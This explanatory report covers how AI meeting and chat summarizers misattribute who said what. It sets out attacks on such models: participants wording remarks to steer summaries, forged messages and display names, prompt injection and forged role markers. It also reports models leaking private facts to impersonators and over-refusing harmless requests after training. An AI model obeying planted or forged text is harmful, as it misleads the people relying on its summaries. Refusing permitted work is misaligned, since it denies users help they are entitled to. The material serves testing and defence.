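Some people try to influence the notes without pretending to be anyone else. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect meeting participants to phrase remarks so that the AI includes them, much as website owners write for search engines. A speaker can announce that a remark is the main point, keep it short, repeat it, and make it early in the meeting or when the subject changes.

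A summary can attribute a statement correctly and still overemphasize it. If Tom calls March the key decision, the summary may accurately report that he said so but give his opinion more space than it got in the discussion.

A speaker who claims to speak for everyone can cause a summary to misattribute their opinion. Suppose Tom tells Priya and Lena, "So our takeaway is that March works." A summary that reads "The team concluded that March works" credits Priya and Lena with his opinion. Tom hasn't lied about anyone in particular, and he may believe that they agree.

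Evron and Schneier give no measurement of how well this works. They rely on related research that found models give too much weight to the start of news articles and to the beginning and end of transcripts. Those findings make the effect plausible, but they don't show how much a participant could gain in a real meeting or whether current models still have the same bias.

A tester could measure this fairly easily by taking a real transcript and writing two versions of one remark, one with the cue phrases and one without, while keeping its speaker, content and position the same. The tester would then count how often the remark appears in the summary and how often the summary credits it to the group. Moving the remark to a different point in the meeting would test the effect of timing separately.

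People try to influence assistants when doing so is easy and profitable. Microsoft (2026) found more than 50 different prompts, from 31 companies in 14 industries, meant to bias AI assistants' recommendations. Those companies wanted to sell products, but a participant with a budget at stake has a similar motive.

### How to test this fairly

A test that uses only forged messages can't show whether the forgery worked. The assistant might have named the same person without the forgery, or it might rarely name anyone. A fair test needs matched versions of the same conversation, with and without the forged message.

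Suppose a tester writes three versions of the March thread that differ in one message. In the honest version, Lena approves the launch herself. In the misleading version, Marcus writes that she approved it. In the control, that message is about something else. The table gives invented results for two assistants, showing how many summaries out of 100 record Lena as approving the launch.

| Version | Assistant A | Assistant B |
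|---|---|---|
| Lena approves | 95 | 30 |
| Marcus writes that Lena approved | 19 | 6 |
| Nobody mentions an approval | 1 | 0 |

Neither assistant is better at telling Marcus's claim from Lena's own approval, since both credit her on his word a fifth as often as on hers. Assistant B makes fewer false approvals from Marcus's claim, but it also rarely credits Lena when she does approve. Its readers still see fewer false approvals, so a tester should report the plain rate as well as the ratio. The control counts the false approvals an assistant invents without Marcus's claim. If that number for Assistant A were 15 instead of 1, most of its 19 errors would have little to do with Marcus.

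A test of copied display names needs to give the model something that differs between the honest and forged versions, such as the account identifier. If the model receives only the label "Lena" in both, the inputs are identical and no model could tell them apart, so the test measures the software that supplies the labels rather than the model.

### Wrong credit and wrong action

If the assistant can also order the printed manuals once legal approves, Marcus's message could lead to a wrong summary, a wrong order, or both.

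| | No order | Manuals ordered |
|---|---|---|
| "Marcus wrote that Lena approved" | Correct | Right credit, wrong action |
| "Lena approved" | Wrong credit, no action | Both wrong |

Testing whether a model misidentifies who sent a text can't replace testing whether the text changes what the model does. Qwen and Mistral accepted a false developer but reported no change in what they would do for him. Edelman and colleagues asked two models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, about the source of text planted in tool outputs, and both misattributed it in all 1,000 conversations. The researchers then changed the planted text so that it was also designed to influence answers about its source. Gemma now misattributed almost none of it and Qwen only 25%, but the planted requests still fooled both models.

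Tests of the assistant's actions also need their own control. If the assistant refuses to order manuals even when Lena herself approves, its refusal after Marcus's message doesn't show whether it detected his deception.

### When the control rate is already near 100%

*MEMARENA* (Zhang and Ma, 2026), a benchmark for personal assistants with long memories, includes an impersonation test that shows why the control matters. Each assistant holds one simulated person's conversations, and other people ask it about private facts. It should refuse 73 of the 144 questions and answer the other 71. In the impersonation test, the people who should be refused claimed either to be the assistant's owner or to have the owner's permission. The models received the conversations that contained the answers. The table shows how often they disclosed a fact they should have withheld.

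| What the person claimed | Qwen3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing false | 94.1% | 99.1% |
| To be the owner | 90.4% | 97.7% |
| To have the owner's permission | 90.9% | 100.0% |

The top row shows that the models gave the facts to almost anyone who asked, so a false identity could hardly increase disclosure. Without that row, impersonation would appear to work at least 90% of the time. The slightly lower figures for Qwen don't show that it resists impersonation. Zhang and Ma conclude that they can't measure the effect of impersonation on models that don't withhold anything in the first place. Other results also show Qwen3-8B withholding little. It disclosed 94% to 98% of the protected facts whether it knew nothing about the person asking, only a name, or also how close that person was to the owner.

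A very low disclosure rate can also mislead, because the assistant may simply not know the answer. When the assistants had to find the facts with ordinary memory systems, they disclosed at most 19% of what they should have withheld. Only 0.6% of the responses that didn't disclose the fact were explicit refusals on grounds of access. Mostly, the assistant didn't know or gave an irrelevant answer. With one exception, these setups also correctly answered at most 3% of the questions they were supposed to answer.

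Zhang and Ma therefore score withholding and helpfulness together:

score = 2*PU* / (*P* + *U*)

Here *P* is the share of forbidden questions on which the assistant withheld the fact, and *U* is the share of permitted questions that it answered correctly. Qwen3-8B withheld 5.9% and answered 100%, which gives a score of about 11%. An assistant that always refuses or always discloses scores 0. An impersonation test is informative only if the assistant starts well above 0, because it must normally treat the owner and a stranger differently for the test to show that a stranger has passed for the owner.

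### Repeated attempts

Ordinary errors happen at some average rate, but a person who wants their words credited to someone else can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If a misleading message works 2% of the time and attempts are independent, someone who sends 50 has about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). They can also learn which wording works best and use only that.

A small test can miss a weakness of this size. If an assistant resists all ten attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 30%. Lowering that limit to about 1% takes roughly 370 attempts without a failure, and these should cover many different conversations and wordings. Testers should also report results for the most successful wording separately, because the average includes weaker wordings that a determined impersonator would stop using.

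## Can models be trained to keep sources apart?

Developers might want a model to name the right participant, for example by crediting a condition to Tom and not to Lena. They might also want it to distinguish documents from the user, so that it never treats a line in Marcus's email as a request from the person reading the summary. Training has helped with both, but the models in these studies still tend to fail when the text is misleading in a way they weren't trained on.

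### Naming everyone in a debate

Researchers were training summarizers to handle speakers before today's assistants existed. *CONFIT*, the 2021 work that counted wrong references in summaries, also trained models to avoid deliberately false summaries and gave them an extra training signal about the speakers, though those models are long out of date.

Abrougui, Lechien and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small-Scale LLMs Balance Content Accuracy and Speaker Faithfulness*, worked with models small enough to run on a company's own computers. They took transcripts of French political debates, removed the speaker labels, capital letters and punctuation, and added typical speech recognition errors. A model could then identify the speakers from the words alone, such as a moderator's "nicolas sarkozy vos solutions".

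A summary counted as correct if it identified every speaker in the debate. A DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on example summaries, summarized 48.3% of debates correctly. Mistral-7B, which was only prompted to work in steps, summarized 17.2% correctly. These percentages would match 14 and 5 debates out of 29.

Fine-tuning probably helped, but the two systems also use different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't show how much. Naming every speaker is also easier than attributing their statements correctly, because a summary that swapped two candidates' positions would still count as naming everyone.

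On five of the company's own debates, the fine-tuned model sometimes misattributed quotes to politicians from its training data. It had learned particular names along with the task. A summarizer fine-tuned on a firm's old meetings could likewise attribute a new employee's promise to a former employee.

### What SpeakerMem-R1 stores

Zheng and colleagues trained a model to write notes for a memory system. Their system, SpeakerMem-R1, keeps two records of a group chat. Ordinary software saves every message word for word, with its sender, time and channel. A language model called the Writer then adds four kinds of notes:

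- lasting facts about a person, including opinions and habits;
- what other people say about that person;
- events and decisions that involve several people;
- the group's norms and shared views.

Each note links to the messages it is based on and has the two name fields described earlier, a source (who supplied the information) and an owner (whom it concerns). When something changes, the Writer adds a new note and keeps the old one.

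One of its rules is risky because it has the Writer attribute a note to the group when one person announces a decision for everybody, with words like "then it is settled". If Tom declares March settled, the memory will record a group decision. The source field will still contain "Tom", but a model that overlooks this field when answering would report that Lena agreed.

Zheng and colleagues first tested the design with large general models writing the notes. The table shows the percentage of SocialMemBench's questions about who said something that each of two models answered correctly when running the whole system.

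| What the model used to answer | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| SpeakerMem-R1 | 80.0 | 83.8 |
| SpeakerMem-R1 without its optional second search | 90.0 | not reported |
| Whole conversation | 73.8 | 82.5 |
| A-Mem | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| HippoRAG | 68.8 | 77.5 |
| Keyword search | 66.2 | 75.0 |
| Mem0 | 11.3 | 17.5 |

SpeakerMem-R1 did well, but judging by the percentages, the test had only about 80 questions. With GPT-5.6-luna, it got just one more answer right than reading the whole conversation did. Both versions got only 4.5% to 9.1% of answers right when asked for every member's position at once, since one missing or wrong person can spoil the answer. Reading the whole conversation didn't help much either. This weakness matters because a meeting summary often has to report several people's positions.

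The original messages contributed more than the notes. Removing the notes lowered accuracy on the full SocialMemBench from 69.2% to 54.8%, while removing the messages instead lowered it to 42.6%. The system's advantage over keyword search depended on the model. On GroupMemBench, it scored 3.3 percentage points higher with DeepSeek but 3.5 points lower with GPT-5.6-luna.

### Rewarding the right name

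Running a large model on every message is expensive, so Zheng and colleagues trained a small one, Qwen2.5-3B, to do the Writer's job. It first learned to imitate example notes. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, it processed each conversation eight times, and training favoured the attempts that earned the most reward. Leaving out some penalties and a discount for earlier steps, the reward is

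reward = 0.20 × valid format + 0.45 × match with reference notes + 0.35 × gain in correct answers

The second part is where the model learns attribution. A note with the right content earns nothing here if its source, owner or kind is wrong. The training software scores the notes about each owner separately, then combines the scores:

score = 0.8 × average over all owners + 0.2 × lowest score for any owner

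If the notes are perfect for three people and missing for a fourth, the average is 0.75 and the lowest score is 0, so the combined score is 0.6. Including the lowest score penalizes notes that neglect someone who rarely speaks. The combined score makes up 80% of the match, and correct links between old and new notes make up the rest.

The third part compares answers based on both records with answers based on the original messages alone, so the Writer gets no credit for questions that the messages already answer.

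Zheng and colleagues tested the small Writer on 305 questions about ten SocialMemBench chats kept out of training. Accuracy rose from 57.4% after imitation to 68.2% after reinforcement learning, close to the 71.5% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved as the Writer.

That is a large gain from only 15 training chats, but it is an overall figure for every kind of question, with no separate result for who said what. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also wrote the reference notes for ten of those chats. If it credited a statement to the wrong person in those notes, the reward would train the small model to make the same mistake.

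### Teaching a model whose instructions count

Work on the second aim began with the question of which instructions a model should obey. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) ranks the text a model receives, with the developer's system message first, followed by the user's messages, the model's own output and, last, tool results. Under this ranking, the model should follow a lower-ranked instruction only if it fits the higher-ranked ones.

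Researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model, on two kinds of examples. In the first, the instructions were compatible. The researchers split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and gave the pieces different levels of priority, and the model learned to respond as if it had received the whole request at once. In the second, the instructions conflicted, and the model learned to respond as if the lower-priority one weren't there.

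In tasks such as summarizing and translating, a model should not treat anything in the text as an instruction. When a text to be translated into Spanish contained a planted command, the trained model translated the command instead of obeying it. Similarly, if Marcus's email contains a command, a summarizer should at most report that Marcus wrote it.

Resistance to attacks improved by up to 63%, and by up to 34% for kinds of attack left out of the training. The model also refused more harmless requests that looked like attacks. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) later extended the ranking to five levels, from the three or four in earlier published methods.

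A model can pass such tests without identifying where a text came from, because it can learn to recognize the typical wording of an attack. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) checked for this by fine-tuning a GPT-3.5 model on data modelled on the instruction hierarchy and giving it system messages with restrictions, for example on legal advice. A sentence telling the model to ignore the restrictions was then added to either the user's message or the system message. Only the developer can lift the restrictions, so the model should obey the added sentence only when it is in the system message. The table shows how often the model refused the user's request.

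| Where the added sentence appeared | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | 100% | 99.8% |
| System message | 74% | 99.2% |

Fine-tuning made the model less sensitive to the source. A test that put the sentence only in users' messages would not have shown this, because the model refused almost every time it appeared there.

### Marking every token with its source

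A chat template marks the role only at the edges of a message, which can be thousands of tokens away from the relevant words. Researchers have tried three ways of marking the source more thoroughly in the model's input.

A model first converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, add a second list that depends only on where the token came from:

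input = embedding of the token + embedding of the source

The four sources are the system message, the user, outside data and the model's own output. The word "approve" then enters the model as different numbers in a user's request than in an email. The software labels the source, so a sender can't change the label by typing something. This adds only about 16,000 numbers to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the model learns them during fine-tuning.

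To test the method, they planted commands in the data telling the model to output the word "hacked", and measured resistance as how often it didn't. Among models trained without any attacks, the method raised average resistance from about 51% to 66%. One attack added a fake answer from the model followed by a new command. Resistance to it rose from 7% with special separators between the parts of the input to 40% with the new embeddings. When the training data already included attacks, the separators alone gave 99% resistance to similar ones. The new embeddings helped mainly with attacks in unfamiliar positions, raising resistance from 83% to 90%.

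Wu and colleagues tested only single exchanges, on models with 8 to 13 billion parameters, and found limited protection against attackers who adapt to the defence. *Context-Aware Hierarchical Learning* (2025) builds on the method by also adjusting individual tokens. Edelman and colleagues cite a similar 2025 proposal by Panickssery and Ackerman, called role embeddings. One version adds the source information again at several layers of the model, to make it harder to overlook.

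Wang and colleagues changed the position numbers instead. A model numbers tokens in order and uses the numbers to work out how far apart the tokens are. In this method, the numbering jumps ahead by a fixed amount, *d*, between the system message and the user's message. If the system message ends at position 8, the user's message starts at *d* + 9 instead of 9. The researchers report that the gap helped models with 8 and 9 billion parameters tell the two roles apart, but they didn't test more than two roles. In a group chat, a gap could mark where Tom's message ends, but the model would still need a name to know whose message comes next.

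The largest change is in *Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang and colleagues, 2026), where the user's words, the model's answer and its reasoning run side by side in separate streams, like columns in a table. At each step the model reads a token from every input stream and writes one to every output stream, using all the earlier rows. Each stream has its own position numbers and its own learned embedding. Little text exists in this form, so language models wrote the training examples. Su and colleagues report better resistance to prompt injection, with performance on ordinary tasks largely unchanged.

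Edelman and colleagues point out that none of these studies tested forged special tokens, which are ordinary characters that imitate the start of a new message. That is a serious gap, because marking every token ought to help most when someone forges a boundary. Resisting a planted command also doesn't prove that a model could identify who wrote it.

Xu and colleagues came close to giving each person in a chat their own mark by attaching voice markers to each turn. These worked about as well as written names, but no better. Participants also change from chat to chat, so a model would have to learn how to use a mark for "participant 3" without knowing in advance who that will be. The mark would identify the account that sent a message, so if Marcus quoted Lena, her words would carry his mark unless the software recognized the quotation.

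### Why ordinary conversations can't teach the right rule

Wang and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on about 2,300 examples in which the user's message could be either data or an instruction. For example, the system message says to classify a question as fact, opinion or hypothetical, and the user writes "What if humans could live forever?" The model should output "Hypothetical" rather than answer the question.

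The model seemed to learn this, but it had instead learned which kinds of task to obey, whichever message they appeared in. Its answers hardly changed when the researchers swapped the contents of the system and user messages. Adding swapped examples to the training data raised its resistance from 33% to 72% against one set of attacks and from 33% to 96% against another.

The model then turned out to use a second shortcut, treating whatever came first as the instruction. Adding a few harmless sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", to the start of the system message cut its success on one test from 100% to below 50%. More examples reduced that problem too, but Wang and colleagues expect this pattern to continue indefinitely, with each repair exposing another shortcut.

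Edelman and colleagues explain why this keeps happening by comparing three rules for working out who sent a message.

| Rule | Normal conversation | Misleading content | Forged marker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge by content | Right | Fooled | Right | Fooled |
| Follow the latest marker, real or forged | Right | Right | Fooled | Fooled |
| Follow the latest real marker | Right | Right | Right | Right |

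With a small network designed by hand, Edelman and colleagues show why normal conversations can't teach a model to ignore forged markers. To find the sender, the network gives each earlier token *j* a score and mostly reads the role at the highest-scoring one. With its settings for following markers, the score is

score(*j*) = κ × *j* + β × (role(*j*) + real(*j*) + η × forged(*j*))

Here role(*j*) is 1 if the token is a word such as "user" or "tool". The next two terms are close to 1 if the token comes right after a real or a forged marker, respectively. The parameter κ gives recent tokens more weight, and β sets the weight of everything in the brackets. The parameter η sets how much forged markers count relative to real ones, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (equally).

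In ordinary training data nobody forges markers, so forged(*j*) is always 0 and η has no effect. The sound rule and the shortcut therefore produce the same outputs and training errors, and adding more ordinary conversations would not determine η.

### When one repair leaves another hole

To see which rule a model learns from training, Edelman and colleagues trained a two-layer model on an artificial language. Users and tools in this language draw their words from different distributions, which stand in for style, and the model has to reply differently to each. The model trained first on mostly unmarked text, where any markers were ordinary characters, and then on conversations with real special tokens. After both stages, it handled normal conversations almost perfectly and resisted forged markers, but misleading content fooled it.

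Next, they trained the model against misleading content. Half the training conversations contained a user message that sounded like tool output, or tool output that sounded like a user message, along with the correct reply. The model learned to resist misleading content but became vulnerable to forged markers. Attacks that combined the two worked both before and after this training. Forged markers now worked because the model's attention had shifted from nearby content to the latest role word after anything resembling a marker.

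They tried the same idea on a full-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B, using their "Who Said What" test. They trained one copy on misleading content and another on forged markers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on examples that neither copy had seen in training.

| Test | Original model | Trained on misleading content | Trained on forged markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conversations | 100 | 100 | 100 |
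| Misleading content | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Forged markers in Qwen's own format | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Other forged markers | 0 | 36.2 | 100 |

Each copy learned to resist the kind of deception it was trained on every time, but still almost always failed against the other kind. This could explain why commercial models that resist many prompt injections still follow requests disguised as the user's.

Edelman and colleagues don't report a model trained on both, though that is the obvious remedy. They accept that such training might stop the forgeries they tested, but they call it brittle because it may not teach a rule that also works against new ones. So they built a detector that doesn't require further training of the model.

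### Training data that would test the rule for people

The same problem arises with names. In most workplaces the lawyer makes most of the legal remarks. If Lena is the lawyer and makes 90% of them, a model that attributes every legal remark to her will be right 90% of the time and will appear to use the labels. The data proposed below would expose such a model, but nobody appears to have trained a summarizer on all of it.

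It starts with one sentence, "I approve the March launch", and changes only where the sentence appears.

| Where the sentence appears | What the summary should report |
|---|---|
| Lena's message | Lena approved |
| Tom's message | Tom approved |
| Marcus's message, after "Lena wrote:" | Marcus quoted Lena as approving |
| An email from Tom quoting Lena, which Marcus forwards | Marcus forwarded an email in which Tom quoted Lena as approving |
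| Marcus's message, after "Lena here, using Marcus's account" | A message from Marcus's account, claiming to be from Lena, approved |

The first two rows swap names. If every sentence appears equally often under each of four people, a model that relies on wording alone will name the right person only 25% of the time, which gives training a large error to correct. Wang and colleagues' swapped messages are the closest precedent, but they used two fixed roles instead of many changing names.

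Nested quotations also need paired training examples. In one version, Lena's message appears elsewhere in the record under her own account, so the summary can credit her directly. In the other, Marcus's quotation is the only evidence of what she said. Without both versions, a model could learn to doubt or believe every quotation.

Training data that contains false claims of authorship should also contain true ones, such as "Lena here, I approve the March launch" sent from Lena's own account, with a summary that says she approved. If "Lena here" appears only in Marcus's messages, the model may learn to treat the phrase as false, just as the GPT-3.5 model learned to refuse whenever it saw a certain sentence. The nearest existing example is a set of three training chats that Zheng and colleagues wrote by hand. Among other things, these chats separate the source of a statement from the person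 it concerns, but they contain only 105 messages in total.

Like Zheng and colleagues' reward, the reward could give no credit for correct content under the wrong name. It would also have to include attribution coverage, so that a model couldn't increase its reward by leaving names out.

Such training has a drawback for recorded meetings, because a model that always follows the label can't correct a transcript that gives Lena's line to Tom. Account names in a chat are more reliable than labels guessed from voices, so the input should identify which kind it contains, and the training data should include both.

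The test should use new names, because the French model carried old ones over to new debates. It should also use a kind of example that was left out of training. For instance, a developer could train the model on exchanged names and nested quotations, then test it on false claims of authorship. A model that passes has probably learned something general about sources. If it fails, as each copy of Qwen did on the deception it wasn't trained on, it has only learned to handle exchanged names and nested quotations as separate tasks.

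## What can the software and people around the model do?

In a chat or an email thread, the platform usually records which account sent each message. If an assistant pastes the senders' names into the text and asks a model for a summary, the model has to work out who said what, even though the platform already recorded it. A safer design has the model write the claims and has ordinary software add the names.

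### Letting software fill in the names

The software first gives every message an identifier and keeps its own record of which account sent it. For the March thread, the record might look like this:

| Message | Account | Name in the directory | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1 | u17 | Priya | "Can we move the launch to March?" |
| m2 | u04 | Tom | "Fine by me if legal signs off." |
| m3 | u22 | Lena (legal) | "I have approved nothing yet." |
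| m4 | u31 | Marcus (supplier) | "Lena said to go ahead." |

If Marcus renamed himself "Lena", his messages would still belong to u31, and the software would still print "Marcus" as long as it takes names from a directory he can't edit.

The model then writes the claims. For each one it gives a message identifier and the kind of statement, and it leaves a gap for the sender, as in "[sender] reported that Lena said to go ahead" for m4. The software looks up m4, fills the gap with "Marcus (supplier)" and links the claim to his message. The finished summary reads:

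- Priya asked whether the launch could move to March. (m1)
- Tom agreed, if legal signs off. (m2)
- Lena wrote that she had approved nothing yet. (m3)
- Marcus (supplier) reported that Lena said to go ahead. (m4)

The model can still cite the wrong message. Suppose it writes "[sender] approved a March launch". If it cites m4, the summary will read "Marcus (supplier) approved a March launch", which looks odd to anyone who knows that suppliers don't approve launches. If it cites m3, the summary will repeat the old error, "Lena approved a March launch", but it will link to her message saying she had approved nothing. A person or a second model can catch that error by comparing one sentence with one message instead of searching the whole thread.

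The software can also check claims about groups. If the model writes that everyone agreed but cites only m2, the software can detect that the citation covers only one of the four accounts and replace "everyone" with Tom's name.

Names inside a message are harder to match to people. Marcus typed "Lena", and if the company has two Lenas, the software can't tell which one he meant unless he tagged her account. Quoted text needs its own entry in the record, linked to the original message if the software can find it and otherwise to whoever quoted it.

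Parts of this design already exist. SpeakerMem-R1 links its notes to the original messages, but a model fills in who the source was. *Don't Just Listen, Try Planning* (2026) describes an assistant for recorded meetings whose answers cite numbered utterances, each with a time and a speaker. According to one example answer, the team decided to use tabs or buttons to switch between a transcript and a summary. The cited remarks on that point come from two of the at least four people who spoke at the meeting. One suggests a tab, and the other replies "yeah yeah tabs are nice". A reader who follows the links can judge whether that was a team decision, which isn't possible from the answer alone.

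### What a correct name can't fix

If the model turns m2 into "[sender] agreed to a March launch", the software will correctly add Tom's name and a working link, but the sentence will still omit his condition. The name and link may even make it more convincing. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes the same problem in memory systems, which can turn hearsay into confident facts when they rewrite their notes. It recommends that these products keep a statement as tentative as the user made it. For promises and approvals, the software could go further and copy the sentence from the message, so that readers see Tom's own words, "Fine by me if legal signs off". This would lengthen the summary only for the claims most likely to cause trouble.

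An account identifier doesn't show who was typing. If someone steals Lena's password and approves the launch, the software will report that Lena approved it and link to a real message from her account. Likewise, if a manager's assistant writes from the manager's mailbox, the software will attribute the message to the manager.

Speaker labels are least reliable in recorded meetings. When people join a call from their own computers, the call software can receive a separate audio stream from each account, so it doesn't have to infer who is speaking. In a shared room, it has to rely on diarization and voice matching. Once the software writes "u22" next to a remark, an inference from a voice looks as certain as the sender of a chat message. The record should therefore mark whether each speaker was identified by account or inferred from voice. For inferred speakers, the link should open the recording,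 because the transcript would repeat any mistake in the label.

### What email authentication proves

A chat platform controls its own accounts, but email arrives from other companies' servers, and a sender can put any address in the "From" line. Receiving servers use three checks against this, all of which concern the domain, the part of an address after the @ sign.

| Check | How it works | What a pass shows |
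|---|---|---|
| SPF | The domain publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, and the receiver looks for the sending server on it | The server may send mail for the domain in the return address, which readers rarely see |
| DKIM | The sending side signs the message, and the receiver checks the signature with a key that the domain publishes | The domain signed the message, and the signed parts haven't changed since |
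| DMARC | The receiver checks that the domain in the visible "From" address matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | The domain that readers see authorized the message |

DMARC also lets a domain's owner ask receivers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

A pass identifies the sending domain but not the person who wrote the email. If an email from Lena's address passes, her company's mail system sent it or authorized somebody else to. Whether Tom could have sent it in her name depends on that system's controls. The checks also don't cover the display name, so a stranger can register a domain that looks like the company's, set up all three checks correctly and send mail as "Lena". A failure doesn't prove forgery either. Forwarding often causes SPF to fail because the forwarding server isn't on the original domain's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer invalidates the DKIM signature.

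The checks also don't show whether the message is true. If Marcus pastes in an email that he says came from Lena, his company's server signs the pasted text along with the rest of his message. But if he attaches her original email as a file, the attachment can keep its own DKIM signature, which software can verify as long as her company publishes the key. An assistant could then treat the attachment as mail from Lena's company and the pasted version only as something Marcus supplied.

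The assistant's software should record the results of these checks outside the message body, where a sender can't imitate them. It should also show the domain of anyone outside the company, as in "Lena (lookalike.example) approved the launch", so the reader has a chance to notice that the message came from outside.

### Comparing the model's idea of a role with the real one

The vendor defences mentioned earlier, such as Microsoft's quarantine and Google's updated models, look for planted instructions. Edelman and colleagues report that Anthropic uses linear probes for the same purpose in Claude Opus 5. Marcus's sentence about Lena isn't an instruction, so these defences would miss it.

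Edelman and colleagues built a detector that uses a probe to read the role the model associates with each token. The software running the model always has access to the true role, so it can raise an alarm if text came from a tool but the model represents part of it as coming from elsewhere.

The probe was trained on fake conversations in which every message was a string of random tokens. Random text has no style, so the probe had to learn how the real tags affect the model. Training required no examples of attacks. Each tool message gets the score of its most suspicious token, so a sender can't hide a short request by padding it with harmless text.

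The researchers tested the detector on two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B, and counted only planted requests that had fooled the model at least once in eight runs. The detector caught more than 99% of them with no false alarms. They compared it with three other kinds of probe:

- probes modelled on those of Ye and colleagues, trained on single messages, from which they picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model;
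- probes trained to recognize planted requests, including ones with forged markers;
- probes trained only on planted requests without forged markers.

The new detector beat all three, and the last kind did worse than the second.

Asking the model "Did I send this to you?" at first worked as well as the probe, but it mostly failed once the planted text was also designed to influence the answer. The probe still caught every planted request. The model writes the answer, so a sender can influence it with an instruction. Asking about every passage also takes much more computation than reading activations the model has already produced.

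These results don't show how well the detector would catch text designed to fool the probe itself. With a preset threshold, the probe raised no false alarms on 1,000 clean tool outputs, but the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%. At that rate, someone who receives 100 emails a day would get a false alarm every two or three days. Only a company with access to the model's activations can use the method.

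The comparison also checks only roles, not individual people. If the model credits Marcus's words to Lena within a single tool output, the comparison would miss the error because every word still has the right role. The platform knows who sent each message, so someone could try the same comparison for participants, but that probe would have to work for names and groups that weren't in its training data.

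### Asking a second model to check the summary

A developer can also have a model review the finished summary. *What's Wrong?* tested this on 200 meeting summaries that people had annotated for nine types of error. One type, "coreference", appeared in 19% of the summaries. It includes statements credited to the wrong person, but also unclear references and missing mentions of people.

The checker was GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model. The table shows how often it was right about whether a summary contained a coreference error.

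| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| One model looks for all nine errors and explains its reasoning | 63% |
| One model looks for all nine errors and answers yes or no | 76% |
| A separate model for each error answers yes or no | 85% |
| A separate model for each error explains its reasoning | 91.5% |
| Always answering "no" | 81% |

A single checker that looked for every type of error at once was less accurate on coreference errors than a baseline that always reported none. The best method beat that baseline with 91.5% accuracy, but it still gave 17 wrong verdicts, and only 38 summaries had the error. Almost a third of its flags would be wrong if all 17 were false alarms, and it would have overlooked nearly half the real errors if all 17 were misses. False alarms were typical when several people had made similar points, which is also when a summarizer is likely to mix them up.

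Another instance of the model then rewrote the flawed summaries. In rankings by GPT-4, where lower is better, the best rewritten versions averaged 3.75, compared with 6.75 for the originals and 4.04 for summaries written by people. The researchers also scored relevance, informativeness, conciseness and coherence, but did not separately score whether the names were right. The top-ranked version was rewritten from the checker's explanations without the transcript, so the rewriting model could not check whether an explanation named the right person.

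A second pass can also make changes nobody asked for, as when the model correcting vocabulary in *OSynth* shortened the transcripts. It would be safer to have the checker list doubtful claims and let the software remove them or send them to a person. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), which builds summaries from extracted facts, has a model check each fact against the source text. Its checklist covers whether the source supports the fact and its context, but has no separate question about who said it. Sood and colleagues' rule for their judge would add that check, because it requires the transcript to support the speaker as well as the content.

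### Correcting speakers during the meeting

Reviewing the summary doesn't help if the transcript already has the wrong name. The people in the room know who spoke, and *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* describes a system that lets them correct the software during the meeting. Everyone gives a short voice sample at the start. After every ten stretches of speech, the system shows a summary of who said what, which averages 38 words, compared with 153 for the transcript. A participant who sees a mistake can say, for example, "Hey Cobi, it wasn't Sara who mentioned overfitting; it was Rosa."

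A language model finds the passage and reassigns it to Rosa. If the passage lasts between 5 and 20 seconds, the system also saves it as another sample of Rosa's voice. A separate automatic step splits stretches of speech in which the software has merged several speakers.

The researchers tested this on 16 recorded meetings. In the table, the diarization error rate includes missed speech and false alarms, which corrections can't change. The last column includes only speech assigned to the wrong person.

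| System | Diarization error rate | Wrong speaker |
|---|---|---|
| No splitting or corrections | 36.32% | 22.05% |
| Automatic splitting | 31.60% | 17.33% |
| Splitting and corrected transcript | 31.94% | 17.67% |
| Splitting and new voice samples | 26.82% | 12.55% |
| Splitting, corrected transcript and new voice samples | 24.70% | 10.43% |

The full system cut wrong-speaker errors by more than half. Correcting the transcript alone was no better than automatic splitting. Most of the benefit of human corrections came from the new voice samples, which helped the software recognize the same people later in the meeting. These samples also worked better than extra samples collected at the start.

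But GPT-4o stood in for all the human participants in this test. It had the correct transcript, yet only about 79% of its corrections were right in a sample the researchers checked from other meetings. The scores also leave out overlapping speech, where wrong labels are most common, so Lena's "No" during Priya's question wouldn't have counted.

Three of the researchers tried a simpler version in live conversations. The software detected nine of their 13 spoken corrections, and a correction typically took 18.5 seconds. In the simulation, the full system received one correction every 104.5 seconds. If each of those took 18.5 seconds to speak, corrections would take up almost 18% of the meeting. Few teams would tolerate that, although typed corrections would interrupt less.

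### Do readers notice a wrong summary?

The simulated participants always knew what had really been said. Real people forget, and the summary itself can change what they remember.

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), Sim, Eiger and Kohno showed people a video of a car hitting a pedestrian. Participants later read either an accurate or a misleading AI summary, then took a memory test. Those who read an accurate summary were right 84% of the time, compared with 45% for those who read a misleading one, according to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026). The effect occurred whether readers believed a person or an AI had written the summary, as Medical Insider reported in *Ошибочные резюме ИИ могут искажать воспоминания о событиях* (2026).

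The researchers also had two consumer AI systems summarize two such clips. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian.

This experiment used video clips and didn't test whether people remembered who had said something. Watching a 25-second animation is also unlike spending an hour with colleagues. The comparison group had read an accurate summary, so part of the gap may come from that summary refreshing their memories. Still, many participants went along with an inaccurate summary of an event they had seen themselves.

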